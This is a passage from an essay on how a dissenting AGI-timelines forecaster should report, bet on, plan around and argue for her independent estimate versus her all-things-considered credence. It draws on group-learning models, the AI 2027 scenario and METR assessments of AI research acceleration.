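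The same is true of the independence thesis, which Conor Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and David Danks defended in 2011. According to this thesis, rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals can form a rational one. For example, someone who tries only the methods she already likes, or has seen others use, may never find the best method by herself. In a group whose members like different methods, somebody will try the best one and the others can copy it. "Rational" here describes a way of choosing what to try, judged by whether it leads people to the best method in the long run. It doesn't follow that the group would benefit if the dissenter believed 20%, or that she would be justified in believing it.

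In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024), Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor modeled scientists with a confirmation bias, who tended to ignore results that seemed unlikely given what they already believed. A moderate bias often helped the group because people didn't abandon a promising method too early. A stronger bias could do harm by keeping some scientists on the worse method. Here too, the benefit came from the work that people kept doing, while the bias itself made them slower to learn from one another's results.

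In *Let's Not Agree to Disagree* (2021), Carlos Santana used earlier models, empirical research and his own simulation to argue that a community could get at least some of these benefits in ways that have fewer drawbacks. He also concluded that if stubbornness is useful in science, it must still include a willingness to change one's mind. One alternative would be for a funder to pay the dissenter to finish her study, which would give her a reason to persist without affecting her credence. Strevens's scheme, in which prestige goes to those who add most to a project's chance of success, would do the same.

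It is uncertain how much forecasters should learn from these models. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that in models like Zollman's, limiting communication helps only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when the problem is hard. The models also use bandit problems, in which nobody learns about a method unless someone uses it. AGI forecasters, by contrast, all see the same new AI systems and benchmark results whichever date they defend, so joining the majority is less likely to make them miss the truth. The models fit better where evidence won't exist unless a dissenter collects it, as with the dissenter's measurements of research teams whose computing power stays fixed.

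### The small people of Flores

The dispute over the Flores skeletons shows how hard it is to tell from real scientific disputes whether belief was necessary. In 2003 archaeologists found the remains of an adult in a cave on the island. The adult was about a metre tall, with a brain roughly a third the size of a modern human's. In 2004 they announced a new species, *Homo floresiensis*. Critics soon replied that this was a modern human with microcephaly, a condition that leaves the brain abnormally small.

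To settle the matter, researchers compared the inside of the skull with the skulls of people who had microcephaly. In 2007 a team reported that the wrist bones were more like those of apes and early human relatives than like ours. In 2016 another team described similar small fossils from elsewhere on the island that were about 700,000 years old, much older than our own species. Most specialists now accept that *Homo floresiensis* was a separate species.

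De Cruz and De Smedt credit the dispute with much of this progress, and they may well be right. But most of the advocates on both sides seem to have believed what they argued, so we can't compare them with advocates who didn't. Someone who gave the microcephaly theory a one-in-five chance of being right would still have had a good reason to compare the skulls, and the wrist bones would have looked the same whoever examined them. Conviction could have mattered more for persistence. Some critics were still proposing new medical explanations in 2014, a decade after the announcement, and people who had only endorsed the idea without believing it might have stopped sooner. It is doubtful that stopping sooner would have been a loss, since the evidence for a separate species had been growing for years.

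### From an hour's discussion to a forecast for 2036

The most promising argument left for real belief is that real believers persist, and the laboratory experiments can't test it. Their participants formed opinions from a sheet of facts, defended them for less than an hour, and could solve their problem by pooling what they knew. The nine forecasters could pool everything they know and still be at 55%, because the deciding evidence doesn't exist yet.

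At least one experiment did use forecasts. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins describes a small study by the psychologist Janet Sniezek in which groups that included undergraduates forecast sales. Discussing the question until everyone agreed reduced the error by 0.8%, a more structured form of argument reduced it by 1.3%, and letting the group pick its best member to decide reduced it by 7.5%. The chosen forecasters would have done even better by holding firm, because after the discussion they moved towards the group's average and their errors grew by 8.5%. This supports holding firm when someone's colleagues have good reason to think she is the best forecaster among them. An evidentialist would agree, but the dissenter isn't in that position, because she regards the eight as her peers.

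A better experiment would vary a dissenter's credence without varying what she knows. Researchers could recruit forecasters who had built their own models of questions that resolve within a year, and pick out those who disagreed with most of their group. They would then randomly choose which of these dissenters saw the others' forecasts. Those who didn't see them would keep believing their independent impressions. Those who did could update as far as they liked, and the researchers would then invite them to defend their original forecasts with the same money and time as the first group. Some would refuse, but the analysis should still include them, because a refusal is one way the group could lose by having members who follow their evidence.

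The researchers could also tell some groups, but not others, what their dissenter currently believed. This would show how much the group's benefit depends on colleagues thinking she is sincere. They would then record whether each dissenter finished her research, how accurate her colleagues became, and how far her own credence drifted without new evidence.

On the figures used earlier for the nine, the dissenter's staying at 20% did more good than harm if it made the study more than about 11 percentage points likelier. She should now be compared with a dissenter who is at 55% but has committed herself to the study, so belief would have to add more than about 11 points to what commitment achieves. If 60% of the committed dissenters finished their research and 71% of the believers did, researchers would need about 290 dissenters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.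 Greitemeyer and colleagues had 14 groups of each kind in 2006. Even a large experiment lasting a year couldn't show who would give up in the fourth year of a five-year study, so researchers would have to follow some of the projects for longer.

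## What a dissenter may report, bet on, plan around and argue for

Nobody has run such an experiment, so the dissenting forecaster has to decide for herself how to use two numbers she can honestly report. Her own model gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Her all-things-considered forecast is 55%, because it also takes into account eight colleagues who copied a single forecast of 90%. People who hear only "20%" will normally take it for her all-things-considered forecast, so she needs to label it whenever she uses it, for example by saying "my own model gives 20%, but counting other people's views I'm at 55%".

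### Answering a survey

If a survey has one box for the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, she should write 55%, since the question is about what she thinks will happen. Suppose she expects the organiser to average the nine answers as though they were independent. Writing 20% to offset the eight copied answers would lower the average only from 86% to 82%, which is slightly closer to what the evidence supports. Even an answer of 0% would leave it at 80%, and anyone who looked up her insincere answer later would get a false idea of what she believed.

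A better survey would ask for both numbers and where they came from. An organiser who knew that the eight had copied the published forecast could average its 90% with her 20% and get 55%. Averaging the 90% with her 55% instead would give about 73%, but that counts the published forecast twice because her 55% already includes it.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports Sam Clarke's October 2022 survey, in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. The two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a well-known report on timelines. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky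 together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, so these three may be fewer than three separate sources.

This partly supports Clarke's suspicion that the timelines in circulation trace back to about ten people, though many respondents named themselves, which is some evidence against it. Anyone could take the survey, and it didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each person. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much checking makes a borrowed view independent. One commenter suspected that some people would rather not admit, even to themselves, that they have no view of their own.

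Kokotajlo once polled people on both numbers and found that their inside views, roughly their independent impressions, had notably shorter timelines than their all-things-considered views. He offered this as weak evidence that information cascades were making timelines longer. The evidence is weak because people who move to a later date after counting other opinions are doing what conciliationists recommend, and there is a cascade only if the people they defer to were also deferring. Kokotajlo added that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so in public, partly because early dates carried more stigma. If he was right, publicly stated opinions were already a biased sample, and a private survey that collected both numbers, labelled, could have helped correct the bias.

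In a comment on Ord's essay for Forethought, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance of full automation of AI research in under two and a half years and a 50% chance in under five. He explained in a footnote that he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to his view before deference, to avoid deference cascades. His view after deference had a slightly wider spread and a later median, but he didn't think the difference mattered much. This compromise does little harm when the gap is small and disclosed in a footnote. The dissenter can't safely copy it, because her two numbers are 35 points apart. If she reported the midpoint, 37.5%, listeners would learn neither her model's estimate nor what she believes.

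Larsen goes further than Greenblatt. He thinks people should generally speak from their inside view, without deference, even if what they say is less accurate on average, because listeners learn more from it. If everyone keeps updating on everyone else, he argues, the group has fewer new ideas, and people end up with vaguer beliefs than the person who first worked the question out. The critic who had called part of his case circular replied that people should instead be clearer about which kind of view they are giving, and suggested arguing from the inside view while acting at least partly on outside opinion.

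The dissenter can follow both pieces of advice if she says which number comes from her own model and which also reflects other people's opinions. Larsen is right that her colleagues learn more from her model than from a 55% that is half made up of their own forecast. But a reader who doesn't know that her 20% leaves out other people's opinions will treat it as her overall judgment and act on it. The 20% may also be less independent than she thinks. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warned that someone who hears a date along with technical reasons for it may believe she is weighing the reasons when she is really trusting the speaker. The post includes suggested wordings for admitting this kind of reliance. In one, the speaker says she has put her own numbers into someone else's framework after 30 minutes' thought and doesn't know whether she accepts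 all its assumptions.

### Betting

She should bet according to her 55% credence that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036, but she can still bet against it. A ticket that pays $100 if 2036 ends without AGI is worth $45 to her but only $10 to a colleague who gives AGI a 90% chance. If she buys it from him for $27.50, each of them expects to gain $17.50, even though she thinks she will probably lose the bet. She should never pay more than $45, even though the ticket would be worth $80 based on her model alone.

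Some forecasters bet in public to show they mean what they say. If the dissenter does this, she should also state her credence, because buying at $27.50 shows only that she gives "no AGI by 2036" more than a 27.5% chance. Her colleague's willingness to sell shouldn't change her credence again, since she has already taken his opinion into account.

The timing suits both of them. He gets money he can spend before AGI arrives, and she gets paid only if it hasn't arrived, when she is more likely to need a salary or savings.

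### Planning her own life

Nobody learns anything about AGI from her choice of pension or training, so the value of dissent has no bearing on either. Suppose a professional qualification would cost her $60,000 in fees and lost earnings, and bring in $100,000 if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036 and nothing if it has. If the probability of AGI by then is 20%, the qualification is worth $80,000 on average and she should take the course, but at 55% it is worth only $45,000 and she should not. If she planned on her model's 20% out of loyalty to her side of the debate, she would take the course and, at 55%, lose $15,000 on average.

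She also shouldn't plan as though AGI were certain to come by 2036. Ord makes this point with Kokotajlo's distribution, which implied a 28% chance of AI at the level of top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% spread over later terms. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

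The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) applies a similar standard to society's plans in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He argues that a plan is bad if it presumes that superintelligence won't come in 2027, and also bad if it presumes that the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback. A dissenter planning her career can meet this standard more easily than a government can. She could keep enough savings to get by if she loses her job early, and still take courses that benefit her career within two or three years.

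### Choosing a research agenda

She can test her model's 20% and use her 55% to judge how much a test would be worth. Her grant application needs both figures, clearly labelled. The study was already a reasonable choice under the earlier criteria for a timeline worth pursuing, and a dispute in November 2026 made its question more pressing.

METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not a large part of the explanation. Tadepalli (2026) says in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR didn't rule out computing power for experiments. He cites a model by Greenblatt in which doubling the usual computing power for experiments speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. He also thinks a company would give its researchers more chips for experiments if they had become more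 productive. The dissenter's study of research teams with a fixed computing budget would help to separate the effect of AI assistance from that of extra computing power for experiments.

Some researchers prepare for early AGI because they expect their work to have more impact if AGI comes early, not because doing so would improve the group's knowledge. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines "leverage" as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be right, and keeps this separate from the timeline's probability. Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because fewer people are working on them, early AGI is riskier, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less.

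A person can sensibly spend her career preparing for early AGI even if she thinks it unlikely, as people who design fire escapes do with fires, provided the work would do enough good if AGI did come early. At a credence of 20% in AGI by 2036, preparing for early arrival is the better choice when it would do more than four times as much good if AGI arrives by then as preparing for late arrival would do if it doesn't. At 55%, it is the better choice even if it would do slightly less good. This is a practical reason to choose the work, and it gives nobody a reason to raise her credence in early AGI. It would remain even if all nine forecasters agreed about 2036 and had nothing more to learn from one another.

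How much leverage early work has is uncertain. The Forethought note accepts that neglect and risk are important but argues for major considerations on the other side. One is that projects that grow over time do most of their good late. For example, Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. Ord thinks that people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. One commenter disagreed, saying that researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never ask how those problems could be solved if AGI came soon.

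### Writing a scenario or essay

The dissenter could write a detailed story in which 2036 ends without AGI, and the details might help her colleagues find mistakes in her model. She should state prominently that she gives this outcome a 45% chance and that her model gives it 80%. Readers can mistake a scenario for a firm prediction when its date is more prominent than its probability, as happened with AI 2027.

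In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They called the scenario their "best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. But when they published it in April 2025, their median forecasts were later than 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he and other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

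Alexander said the date stayed because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested that readers treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one. The most likely year can easily be earlier than the median, because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. In the later distribution that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

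In the comments on Ord's essay, one reader said that choosing the most likely year over the median still seemed a bit disingenuous. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors replied that it was fine as long as the year lay roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were transparent about it. The co-author explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and his median was 2027 when they started writing. By the time he moved to 2028, the draft was nearly final and redoing it would have taken a lot of work. The co-author conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between the different authors' views, and said that they had also considered the importance of telling people that things could get crazy very soon, though perhaps this didn't affect the decision.

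Another commenter suggested a better reason for an early date. Someone who plans a project step by step may estimate four months and still expect it to take six, because something usually goes wrong and she doesn't know what. A scenario describes particular events, so it tends to omit delays that its authors expect but can't name. The first reader replied that, in that case, the authors really expected a date between 2028 and 2031, and 2027 was the date if nothing went wrong.

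The charge of misleading the public is partly right. Alexander disclosed the later medians at launch, and the team says it emphasised its uncertainty several times in the scenario itself, so there was no deception. But the title was a bare date, and many people who heard it never saw the qualifications. AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, complains that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, and that several newspapers exaggerated how far the forecast had moved by comparing the old most likely year with a newer median. It admits that this second point was tricky, since it hadn't reported the old medians very prominently. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, which they should have said next to the title from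 the start.

The scenario's precision also did some good, because its concrete claims could be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared them with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the two had depicted, which they later revised to about 75%. They also planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which is a way to get dissent without asking anyone to believe anything. By contrast, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone will be able to score that prediction.

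In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If it does, *AI 2027* will look far-sighted, but its title won't describe what its authors believed in April 2025 any more accurately.

An essay that argues for a late AGI date needs the same kind of label. Fleisher's defence of asserting what one only endorses depends on the audience knowing that the assertion is a move in a debate, and an online essay reaches many people who won't know that.

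### Advising an official

An official who asks when AGI will arrive wants a number to act on, so the dissenter should begin with 55%. She can then explain that her own model gives 20%, that a published forecast gives 90%, and that much depends on whether AI research stalls without more computing power, which nobody has measured yet. She should also mention that her eight colleagues all took their number from that forecast, because otherwise the official may reasonably think eight experts have checked it.

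The order matters because an official may choose whichever number is most convenient. Ord fears that many ministers who hear that the date is uncertain will feel free to believe any timeline in the credible range. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also think it credible that it won't erupt. An adviser who presented 20% and 90% as two respectable opinions, with no view of her own, would make this mistake easier.

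Some decisions should be the same whether the probability is 20% or 55%. If an emergency plan costs a twentieth of the damage it would prevent, the official should pay for it at either figure. Arguing about her model in that meeting would waste the official's time and might suggest that the plan depends on who wins the argument.

She should also give a range of dates. Ord thinks most people would take a median of four years to mean about three to five, when the forecaster may give a 10% chance of one year or less and a 10% chance of more than 25. When a reader asked how to explain this to people who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That is clear, but its accuracy depends on who counts as a leading forecaster, since the expert panel's median was 2050. Another reader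 suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American colleges do with admission test scores.

### When to stop

Her credence should change whenever the evidence changes, so she doesn't need to set a point at which to give it up. But she has to decide when to end the study and when to stop arguing publicly for the view, and she will decide more honestly if she has written down her conditions in advance.

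Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how to do this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). In January 2026 she forecast the best time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. A model with a time horizon of five hours completes about half of the tasks that take a human expert five hours. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but in March she wrote publicly that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, ten months before they were due.

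Conditions like these can fail when the measurement changes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some more open-ended ones. A score on the new set may not be comparable to the scores Cotra was forecasting. A dissenter who promises to give up her view at a certain score should say which test she means and what she will do if the testers replace it.

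METR still found exponential improvement in some abilities. How much this should change a late forecast depends on the reason for the forecast. It undermines most of the case for someone who expected models to fail at long software tasks, but less of the case for someone who thinks judgment is the bottleneck. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The dissenter's own claim is that research will slow if computing power runs short. Time horizons don't test that directly, because they measure what models can do, not what it took to build them.

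METR's work inside Anthropic is closer to her question. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Many forecasters moved to earlier dates because of the assessment, and the dissenter should count it as one source however many of them cite it.

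Several sceptics gave reasons for not moving that far. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed his mind after working out what they implied. He had relied on a figure that AI made each researcher at Anthropic seven times faster. On his assumptions, the company would then rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. A survey at OpenAI implied a speedup of only about 1.3 times. He also pointed out that people with long timelines usually expect the delay to come after AI research is automated, when AI has to learn about other fields, and METR's assessment had no evidence about that step. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with company data on real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those recorded inside OpenAI and 41 times as long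 as Google's.

Both are arguing from evidence, so people can take them seriously without appealing to the value of dissent. Erdil also still expects a late date, though an earlier one than before. Ord's essay gave Erdil's median for full automation of remote work as 2045, and by the end of November 2026 Erdil was giving 2040 for full automation.

Suppose the dissenter's 55% dates from before METR's assessment and includes a 50% chance that progress will stall without more computing power. She judges that a doubling of Anthropic's pace was 40% likely if progress doesn't depend on extra computing power and 10% likely if it does. Her chance of a stall should then fall from 50% to 20%, and her credence in AGI by 2036 should rise from 55% to 76%. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic was probably also running many more experiments, its faster pace is less surprising if progress does depend on computing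 power. If she therefore raises the 10% to 25%, her chance of a stall should be 38% and her credence in AGI by 2036 about 63%.

Her study is still useful in both cases. Its expected benefit to each person's accuracy is 64% of the original figure if she moves her credence to 76%, and 95% if she moves it to 63%. She should therefore change her credence at once, correct the number she gives to officials, and probably continue the research. She should end it if her measurements show that teams with a fixed computing budget hardly slow down, or if someone with better access to the companies' data is already doing the same work. She should also end it if AGI seems likely to arrive before she can finish, which is a serious risk for a five-year study.

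The dissenter should stop arguing publicly for her date when she can keep it only by finding a new reason each time an old one fails. Changing reasons isn't always a bad sign. The bottleneck Tadepalli describes was already a common argument among people with long timelines before METR's assessment, so they didn't invent it to explain away the result. But if her argument about a computing shortage fails its test and she then argues that regulation will delay AGI to the same year, her colleagues should be suspicious.

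She can also check whether she treats good and bad news alike. Tadepalli called the reaction to METR's assessment "suspiciously asymmetric". Mowshowitz, who thought the moves towards earlier dates were in the right direction, asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. Someone who already expected a large acceleration should hardly have changed their forecast when METR reported one. Anyone who made a big change should have been ready to shift towards later dates if METR had found no acceleration. Before she begins her own study, the dissenter can write down what credence she would have after each possible result.

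### The early-date minority of 2021

People who defend an unpopular date today sometimes find encouragement in the forecasters who, in about 2021, expected AGI soon. According to AI Futures Project's record, Kokotajlo's median that year was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060. Lifland then assumed, as a rule of thumb, that people interested in AI safety were biased towards short timelines. Nearly everyone whose forecasts Todd scored has since turned out to have underestimated AI, and Lifland now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

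Kokotajlo was much closer than Lifland on how fast AI would improve, though AGI has not yet arrived. But this success can't show that his confidence in 2021 was justified. Suppose the evidence then supported a 15% chance of AGI by 2029 and a forecaster gave 50%. If AGI comes in 2029, she will score better than a colleague who said 15%, even though the colleague's forecast matched the evidence. People also more easily forget forecasters whose early dates passed without AGI.

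Kokotajlo held a minority view for years, but he changed its date whenever he thought the evidence had changed, so he isn't a good example of holding firm either. His median was around 2070 in 2018 and around 2050 in early 2020, and by November 2020 he gave about even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030. His median reached 2027 in late 2022, stayed there for two years, then moved later, to 2030, during 2025. His median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and was earlier still by August.

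Lifland's reasons for moving to an early date were more mixed. He moved from 2060 to 2050 in 2022, after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks. By mid-2024 his forecast was 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. They may have given him good arguments, or he may just have absorbed their opinions. To judge whether either man's forecast was reasonable when he made it, one would have to consider only the evidence and arguments he had that year and ignore what AI has done since.
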